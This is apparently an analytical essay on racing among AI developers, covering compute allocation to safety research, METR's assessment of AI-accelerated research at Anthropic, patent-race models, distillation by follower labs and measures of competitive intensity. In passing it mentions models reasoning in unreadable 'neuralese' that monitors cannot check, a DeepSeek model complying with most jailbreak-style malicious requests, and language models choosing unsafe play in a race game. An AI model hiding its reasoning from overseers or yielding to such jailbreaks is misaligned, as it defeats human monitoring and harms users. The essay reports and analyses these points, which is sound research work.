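Gan allows customers to lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. If customers give up a constant share of their compute throughout, safety research can grow from 5% of all compute to 14.8%, while the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value, because each extra unit of compute is worth less to them than the last.

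Extra safety compute has diminishing returns too. If s is the percentage of compute in safety research, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5).

At 14.8%, safety research has nearly three times as much compute, but learning is only 36% faster. Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models already in use.

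The lab does better by concentrating safety research early in takeoff, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. With this timing, customer funding lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if moving at full speed is less dangerous. Of the rules Gan tested that could also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

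Which source takes less from customers for the same reduction in hazard depends on what happens when takeoff ends. The lab then no longer needs capability research, which may free half of its compute for customers. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps to 95%, and each month of delay postpones that increase. If the chips don't suit customers' needs, finishing sooner is worth less to them. The table compares the two sources, starting from the allocation with 14.8% in safety research. The last two columns show how much each source reduces cumulative hazard per unit of services that customers lose.

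| Customers' share of compute after takeoff | Immediate rise in the value of services | Reduction if customers pay | Reduction if research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers' share after takeoff is 63.5%, which would raise the value of their services by 34%.

A lab that already does a lot of capability research should take more compute from it, because each percentage point it gives up causes less delay. Gan estimates that once capability research exceeds 64% of compute, taking compute from it causes less delay than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that cutting research would free. Gan argues that Anthropic is above that point because at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes free users,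 safety research and other internal uses. Subtracting free users, based on Tom's Hardware's figures, leaves about 66%. Gan also cites Anthropic's figure that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, capability research and the company's other uses of Claude together took about 62% or slightly more, which is too close to 64% to show whether Anthropic is above the turning point.

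Customer funding helps a racing lab because it doesn't let a rival get ahead on capabilities. But it may be expensive, because the lab gives up profitable sales and may lose customers for good. Gan's model includes neither effect, because it measures customers' losses rather than the company's and represents rivals only by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Other proposals take much more compute away from capability research. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to temporarily pause work on improving frontier models. Regulators could enforce this by making companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would also stop dedicated safety research. Another option sets minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, for example 70% and 25%, leaving at most 5% for capability research. By Gan's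 formula, that would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 33. Dean and Larsen's milder version allows 15% for capability research. In a post introducing the plan, they roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay very rapid self-improvement by a year.

A lab could also do its safety research first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a lab that puts all its compute into safety, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. If the lab starts a year late and its compute quadruples in that year, it can follow the path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use much of the rest for more safety research.

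Whether this is enough depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows if nobody had done any safety research. With all compute devoted to safety, researchers would need about 17 months to remove that much danger. If they were only half as productive as Gan assumes, they would need more than 34 months. Development may take at most 30, so the regulator could not keep its promises on both safety and delay.

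### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Automating AI research could change the race more than any other kind of capability research, because a lab can use a better model to build the next one faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether this is happening. Over 11 weeks, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

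METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Several estimates, some from Anthropic, point to faster progress but vary widely.

| Measure | Estimated multiple |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
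| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Speed-up according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Productivity gain reported by staff using the best internal model | About 12 |

The first and last figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the second and third from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Opus figure is from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

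The staff's figure is so much higher partly because people can overestimate how much a tool helps them. But even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the whole company would not work 12 times as fast, because an engineer who writes code in minutes may still have to wait days for an experiment. If AI made half the steps in a project 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

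METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the causes add together, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is hard to reconcile with the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which ties progress to compute growth and rules out, by assumption, a loop in which software alone keeps improving itself. More compute for experiments may still have helped, since Anthropic's spending on training, research and its own use of Claude grew about fivefold in a year.

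AI progress can speed up without becoming a self-sustaining loop, in which AI systems keep accelerating research without more people or chips. Suppose the first improvement in AI takes 10 months, and each one after it takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each improvement also makes research 1.3 times as fast, the next two take 11.5 and 13.3 months, so progress slows. If each makes research twice as fast, the next two take 7.5 and 5.6 months, so progress accelerates. A single year at double speed is consistent with either pattern.

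People also remain in charge of the process. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

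The evidence that such a loop is far away is weaker. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that meeting this threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also thinks a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It is far from certain that it will compound, because the estimate of the current speed is so uncertain.

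A developer's published measures may also lag behind its actual progress. METR found that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Why automation makes a lead more valuable

Gan's models assume that, with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Suppose two labs with constant compute follow the same path, but one starts three months after the other. Capability runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end.

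| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The follower stays three months behind, but the gap in capability grows almost sixfold. A three-month lead that matters little today could therefore matter a great deal later, which gives both labs more reason to hurry now.

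The leader needs some further advantage for its lead in months to grow as well, and more compute could provide it. Parrack argues that compute increasingly supplies labour as AI improves, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. A leader could also use its models to attract customers and investors, then spend the money on chips that its rivals need.

So far, labs that are behind have kept the gap small by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They use methods that American labs have already proved, and train models on the outputs of American models (distillation). A lab that keeps its best models to itself gives its rivals less to learn from. Between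 July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of METR's report. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the missing details could help others go faster.

Pacing wouldn't necessarily end this kind of research. IFP notes that under its proposal, automated research could still improve capabilities much faster than today.

### Why rivals choose the same projects

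Competition affects which projects developers choose as well as how fast they work. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows that firms competing for a single prize tend to choose projects that are too similar and too risky from society's point of view.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B a 40% chance, independently of each other. If both labs have a working method, each has an even chance of winning.

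| Choice of methods | Expected payoffs | Chance that a lab succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 30 each | 60% |
| One chooses A and the other B | 48 for A, 28 for B | 76% |

A single owner of both labs would try both methods. But neither lab wants to be the one that tries B, since that lab would earn 28 instead of 30. If B were also the safer method, the labs would neglect it even though they had no objection to safety.

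Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The Direction of Innovation*, find two reasons why competing firms choose the wrong projects. Firms race towards easy inventions, and they don't receive the full value of the later work their discoveries make possible. Both could work against safety research. A method for detecting deceptive outputs from any company's model might take years and help every developer, so a company may prefer a trick that might take weeks and raise only its own test scores. Bryan and Lemus also show that ordinary patents and prizes don't correct this problem and can make it worse.

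*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that the best problems can also attract too many researchers. Suppose seven teams compete to solve a problem worth 100, and three compete to solve one worth 40. If the teams on each problem have equal chances, each team expects about 14 on the first problem and about 13 on the second. No team would gain by switching, even if four teams could have solved the larger problem almost as quickly as seven. As in Loury's patent race, each team ignores how much it reduces the others' chances of winning.

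The spread of reasoning models looks like this kind of crowding. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, Google had an experimental reasoning model by December, and DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had their own by the end of February. Once OpenAI had shown that longer reasoning worked, its rivals could skip much of the search for a promising direction. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, used to take 90% to 99% of training compute, but developers now rely heavily on other methods, including training models to reason.

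A monopolist would probably have pursued the method too, because it worked so well, so the fact that everyone adopted it doesn't prove that too many labs worked on it. The harm from competition would be the duplicated work and the methods nobody tried, and outsiders can see little of either.

The choice between capability methods also affects safety. Many reasoning models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people look for signs of deception, though the text may be incomplete or misleading. A model could instead reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese". Larsen and Dean list avoiding neuralese among the safeguards that use a developer's resources less efficiently. If neuralese works better, a lab that avoids it will fall behind any rival that doesn't, even if both spend the same share of their compute on safety research.

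## Does being near the frontier make a developer race?

A lab that falls behind its rivals could hurry, take more risks or give up, while a lab in front could press on or relax. Economists have worked out when each response makes sense, mostly for firms competing for a patent.

### What should leaders and followers do?

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues study races in which past research counts toward winning, so a firm can get ahead. They find that even a tiny lead can end the race if firms can see each other's progress and the follower has no way to jump in front. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and finishing the research would cost the follower 20. If the leader can match the follower whenever it speeds up, the follower would spend 20 and win nothing, so it drops out. The leader then stops racing and can work at the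 speed it would choose without a rival.

The outcome changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Suppose the follower has a 30% chance of a discovery that would win it the prize of 100. Its expected winnings are 30, more than the 20 it spends, so it stays in the race and the leader has to keep working hard.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar conclusions. In their 1985 model, which leaves out luck, a follower gives up once it is far enough behind. In their 1987 paper, *Racing with Uncertainty*, luck affects each step, both firms try harder as the gap between them narrows, and the leader tries harder than the follower.

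Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a related pattern among British firms, whose innovation, measured by patents, first rose and then fell as competition increased. Their explanation is that closely matched rivals innovate to escape competition, while a firm that is behind has less reason to catch up if competition would leave it little profit once it had.

These results are about effort, but a follower can also change how much risk it takes. Suppose one lab is 10 points ahead of another. A careful method would add 5 points to either lab's score, while a reckless one would add 20 points or nothing, with equal chances. If both are careful, the follower is certain to lose. If only the follower is reckless, it wins half the time, so being behind gives it a reason to take the risk. The leader then does better by being reckless too, because that raises its chance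 of winning from 50% to 75%.

A follower could therefore spend less than the leader and still be more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, the leader can be careful only if its lead is large compared with its enmity towards the follower.

### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the SAFE and UNSAFE model, looked for these responses in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and asked each to play a technology company competing against one other participant. Some people failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out, so the main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

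In each round, each participant chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, with an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and participants who tied shared the prize.

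The winner, but not the losers, could still have a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In a group with a 60% maximum, a winner that had been unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

The table gives a participant's expected points from a nine-round race in which each side makes the same choice throughout.

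| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 60% and 90%, a participant who expects the rival to be safe should be safe too. But a participant who expects the rival to be unsafe earns more by being unsafe, even at 90%.

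Participants acted unsafely 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was close to zero (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group was about a third of a standard deviation less safe than the others. However, the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups, so the level of risk may not explain the whole difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

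Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival's last move had been unsafe. The odds were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. The effect was weaker in the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, if the participant had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

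The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. The effect of position depended on what both participants had done in the previous round. Adding the coefficients in the paper's fullest model gives the following changes in the odds of an unsafe choice when a participant is one step further behind.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of being unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
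| Participant safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

Falling behind was associated with more risk-taking only among people whose last choice was safe. Even after two safe choices, the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). Among people whose last choice was unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again. This may be because reckless people get ahead by taking risks, rather than because being ahead makes them reckless.

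The rules also gave people who were behind a special reason to be unsafe, because someone too far behind to win could collect the extra 1.4 points each round without risking a setback. But a real developer in second place can still lose its customers or face lawsuits after an accident. The experiment also can't show whether people would have been safer without a rival, because everyone in it had one.

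### Do language models behave the same way?

In August 2026, Pham, Domingos, Han and colleagues published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people averaged 56%.

The models also responded differently to their position. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it was unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt described the executive's attitude to risk. In the seven models that Pham and colleagues tested with a range of such descriptions, changing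 the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

One sentence in the prompt could therefore matter far more than the state of the race, which makes the results a poor guide to how companies behave. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Even a model that fully understood the game and played exactly as people do would only reproduce how people play a short game for small sums, with no investors to satisfy, no staff to keep and no accidents that harm others.

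### How do followers keep up?

In the patent models, whether a follower gives up depends on its chance of catching up. AI developers can improve that chance by learning from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether such learning could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

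| Way of keeping up | What it could save | Why it may not close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding better methods | Possibly a lot | Leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more |
| Copying the leader's methods | The cost of finding out what works | Copying takes months, and leaders copy followers too |
| Distilling the leader's models | Perhaps several-fold less compute | Smaller models absorb less, and leaders can withhold their best models |

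Followers can copy a leader quickly even when the leader reveals little. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because others put more effort into doing something once somebody has shown it is possible. But a follower that learned the leader's methods on release day might still need three months to train its own model, while the leader moved further ahead.

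Proof that something is possible can also bring new competitors into a race. An unnamed source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. The company was looking for an ambitious project, and ChatGPT persuaded its chief executive that language models were a good bet. If the account is right, OpenAI's lead helped create one of its rivals.

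Distillation needs little data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A distilled model's performance depends on its size. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scores 71.5% on a test of hard science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

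American companies may distill each other's models. Elon Musk told a federal court that this was "standard practice" among AI companies (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*). But distillation is more useful for staying close to the leader than for taking the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distilling Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it. According to another report, ByteDance banned the practice because it wanted to avoid angering the White House.

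### How much is following worth?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they weren't following them. This estimate is based mainly on compute. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs. IFP calculates from past progress that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

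If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, these figures imply that distillation is worth about a fourfold increase in compute. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and the 6.5 months that distillation recovers are worth two. That fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, but both estimates draw on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, so they aren't independent. The value of compute is also uncertain. A tenfold advantage would be worth about 11 months on IFP's figures, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at one to two years.

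ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of its benefits. A follower can also wait until training data and practice tasks for its models become cheaper, hire people who know what worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American labs hold models back while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

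Recent restrictions offer a rough test of what happens when it gets harder to keep up with the leading developers. Anthropic claims that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In November 2026, an American rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai then missed the planned date for its next flagship model, partly because of the defences against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. It has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

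Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mostly slow updates to existing models, whereas a shortage of compute delays flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

The followers haven't given up so far, although the patent models predict that a firm with no chance of catching up would. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has released an improved version of an older model. It is too early to know whether they will continue. But smaller Chinese labs can't easily slow down, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors, according to Mint's *America’s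 new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Such a lab could rush to release models in order to survive, even if it had no hope of reaching the frontier.

### What happens to the gap if the leaders slow down?

If followers depend on the leaders, slowing the leaders also slows the followers. Suppose that the leading American labs are 6.5 months ahead of Chinese labs, and all of them work at half speed for a year. If Chinese labs kept to their old speed, the lead would shrink by six months, to half a month. But Chinese labs would also have less to copy. If following always recovers half of the lead that compute alone would give, the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to seven, and the actual lead from 6.5 months to 3.5. If the slowdown continued, Chinese labs would catch up after 26 months, instead of the 13 it would take at their old speed.

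American labs could give up half the compute they use to develop models and still keep most of their lead. They would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months of the lead from compute. On the same assumption about following, the actual lead would fall by about 1.6 months, to just under five.

The leaders could instead keep working at full speed but release each model later. Their capabilities would grow as fast as before, so this isn't pacing, but followers would have older models to learn from. The table starts from ChinaTalk's estimates of a seven-month gap between public models and another two months of hidden progress, then adds a six-month delay to every American release.

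| How far the delay sets followers back | Gap between public models | Leaders' actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

The bottom row shows what ChinaTalk expects, which is that followers lose roughly as many months as the leaders wait. Public models would then look as far apart as they do now, but the leaders' actual lead would grow by six months. In the top row, the leaders' research would be as far ahead as before, but customers would see Chinese models that were almost as good, which would put the leaders under pressure to release sooner.

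These calculations treat the American labs as a single developer. Like Parrack's argument, they give little reason to think a lab could slow down alone without falling behind, because its American rivals don't need to distil its models to keep up.

### Can a lab stay near the frontier without pushing it forward?

Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models, which gives it a reason to stay near the frontier that is unrelated to winning. Its public statements were weaker than a promise to stay just behind the leader, though many people believed it had made one.

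Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had used its first Claude model for safety research before releasing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2023 interview that the company had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In another interview, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than others, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". None of these statements ruled out releasing the best model.

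The stronger version comes from private conversations. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid making the race worse. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, also understood that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier. Leaked material for other investors suggested the opposite, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

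The dispute intensified in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it beat its rivals on most common tests. Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people either about its willingness to push the frontier, if the claim was true, or about Claude 3's performance, if it was false. They also objected that the company had gained staff and goodwill from people who thought it wouldn't push the frontier.

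Defenders replied that Anthropic had never made such a promise, and that Claude 3 was only about as good as the GPT-4 models OpenAI already sold. One employee said that even before joining, he had never had the impression that Anthropic would stay behind. Others pointed out that Anthropic's published safety policy tied the company's speed to its safety measures, not to its rivals' progress.

The public record supports the defenders' claim that Anthropic broke no official promise, but it doesn't settle what Amodei told people privately. Several people who had spoken to the company came away with the same impression, which suggests they didn't simply invent it. Either way, an intention that Anthropic never published gave rivals no reason to slow down, since they couldn't check it or rely on it.

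Anthropic used to present itself as a cautious follower, but its *2028* (2026) calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and with less safety work. It also argues that a large lead would leave more room for caution and make it easier to negotiate with China about safety.

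Anthropic argues that Chinese labs take less care, noting that only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings fit the prediction that followers take more risks. But Anthropic is judging its own competitors, and Chinese labs also have less money and work under different laws, so being behind may not be the reason for the difference.

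Anthropic's argument is about countries, but it applies equally to companies. If a close Chinese rival pressures American labs to cut corners, a close American rival should too. By this reasoning, Anthropic's presence at the frontier alongside OpenAI makes both companies less careful.

### Does one more frontier lab speed up the others?

People who think that Anthropic has sped up the race point out that few companies can match OpenAI's best models. In late October 2026, only Anthropic was close to OpenAI at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had a comfortable lead and less reason to hurry. Even a company that did not care about catastrophic risks might have used the extra time to fix faults before a release. Another successful lab may also convince investors and governments that they need to join the race.

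The opposing argument is that somebody else would have taken Anthropic's place. Its staff might have stayed at OpenAI or started a less careful company, and Google and Amazon could have spent the money they invested in Anthropic on their own models. Amodei argued in 2023 that Google's reaction to ChatGPT might matter ten times more than anything Anthropic had done. Gaps between labs also change quickly. By mid-November 2026, Google's best model was at most five points behind OpenAI's, so OpenAI would have had a close rival even without Anthropic.

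The effect of an extra lab on racing probably depends on how many labs there already are. In Gan's model, a third or fourth lab makes the others race much harder, but a fifth doesn't. In Armstrong's model, a new lab matters only if it narrows the gap between the best two. In both models, it is plausible that Anthropic added a lot of pressure when few labs were at its level, and that it would add less if many were.

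Even if Anthropic sped up the race by joining it, leaving now might not slow it down. Its rivals would keep what they had learned from its models, and they could hire its researchers and rent the chips it gave up.

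## How can the intensity of competition be measured?

Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, so commentators judge how hard developers are competing from things they can measure, such as how often the lead changes, how far apart the best models are, and how soon one release follows another. Most of these measurements could be the same even if every developer were moving at the speed it would choose without rivals.

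### Changes of the lead

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models then held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and concludes that competition has become much fiercer.

But Epoch AI's count of leading models includes cases where a company replaced its own model. The September 2026 version of the data also has 17 leading models after GPT-4 up to June. Eight of them replaced a model from the same company, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times.

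| Company in the lead | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | |

OpenAI led for 80% of the time between the first and last dates in the table. It often held the lead for about half a year at a time, while improving its own record every few weeks. A monopolist that released a slightly better model every seven weeks would produce the same median time between records.

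Faster progress also shortens leads, even if rivalry doesn't increase. A lead of 4 points lasts about seven months if the follower improves by 7 points a year, but only three and a half if it improves by 14. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. That alone would have cut a lead of 352 days to about 185, close to the length of OpenAI's three longest leads in the table. Adjusted for the acceleration, OpenAI was about as dominant in 2025 as GPT-4 had been in 2023. However, rivalry may have caused some of the acceleration, in which case the adjustment hides part of rivalry's effect.

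Some changes in the lead are too small to confirm. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on its index, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI's July data put Fable 5 behind by 0.3 points, and its September data put it ahead again by 0.8. The scores changed because Epoch AI recalculates old ones when it adds tests and models. Most leading models' scores moved by less than a point between July and September, but that of Meta's Muse Spark fell by two. These changes are smaller than the uncertainty in a leading model's score, which is about three points either way.

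### The gap between first and second

A gap in points means little to most people, but dividing it by the speed of the frontier turns it into time:

months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

The frontier score measured by Epoch AI has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a gap of 2 points corresponds to 12 × 2 ÷ 15 = 1.6 months. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year, the gap is 1.7 months. Uncertainty in the scores affects the result much more than the choice of growth rate. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a follower measured as 2 points behind could be anywhere from slightly ahead to about five months behind.

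An observer can also look up when the frontier first reached the follower's present score. The two methods can disagree because the frontier rises in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0, on 20 April 2026. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier to 161.7. At 15 points a year, the gap of 10.7 points equals a lag of 8.6 months, but the first model to reach 151.0, Gemini 3 Pro, had done so only about five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points, which equals 6.4 months at the same rate. By Epoch AI's dating method, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023.

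The measured gap also depends on the index. When Fable 5 was one point ahead on Epoch AI's index in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic nearly 5 points ahead of every other lab. The two scales aren't comparable point for point, but one showed a near tie and the other a clear lead. They still disagreed in November, when only Epoch AI's index showed Anthropic and OpenAI tied.

Two labs may be close in measured capability because they buy the same chips, copy each other's methods or both score near the maximum on old tests. None of these causes involves racing, but a small gap from any cause can still make labs race, as it does in Armstrong's model.

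### How often do developers release models?

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists 338 releases of frontier and major open models between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 15 a month. The pace of releases rose sharply from the second quarter of 2024 among the models that *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) tracks. Lists like these include small and cheap models as well as flagships, so a developer can raise the count without advancing the frontier.

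Counting only releases that improve on a lab's earlier results is more informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) put the median time between a lab's advances on benchmarks at 2.6 to 4.75 months, depending on the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic had the shortest intervals.

A short interval between releases may only mean that a lab is dividing the same progress into smaller steps. A lab that gains 15 points a year could release one model that is 15 points better or five that are each 3 points better. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 less than a month after that. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 (149.6 against 150.0), although OpenAI had also tried to make it warmer in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, a gain of almost 4 points over GPT-5.1 despite the shorter interval.

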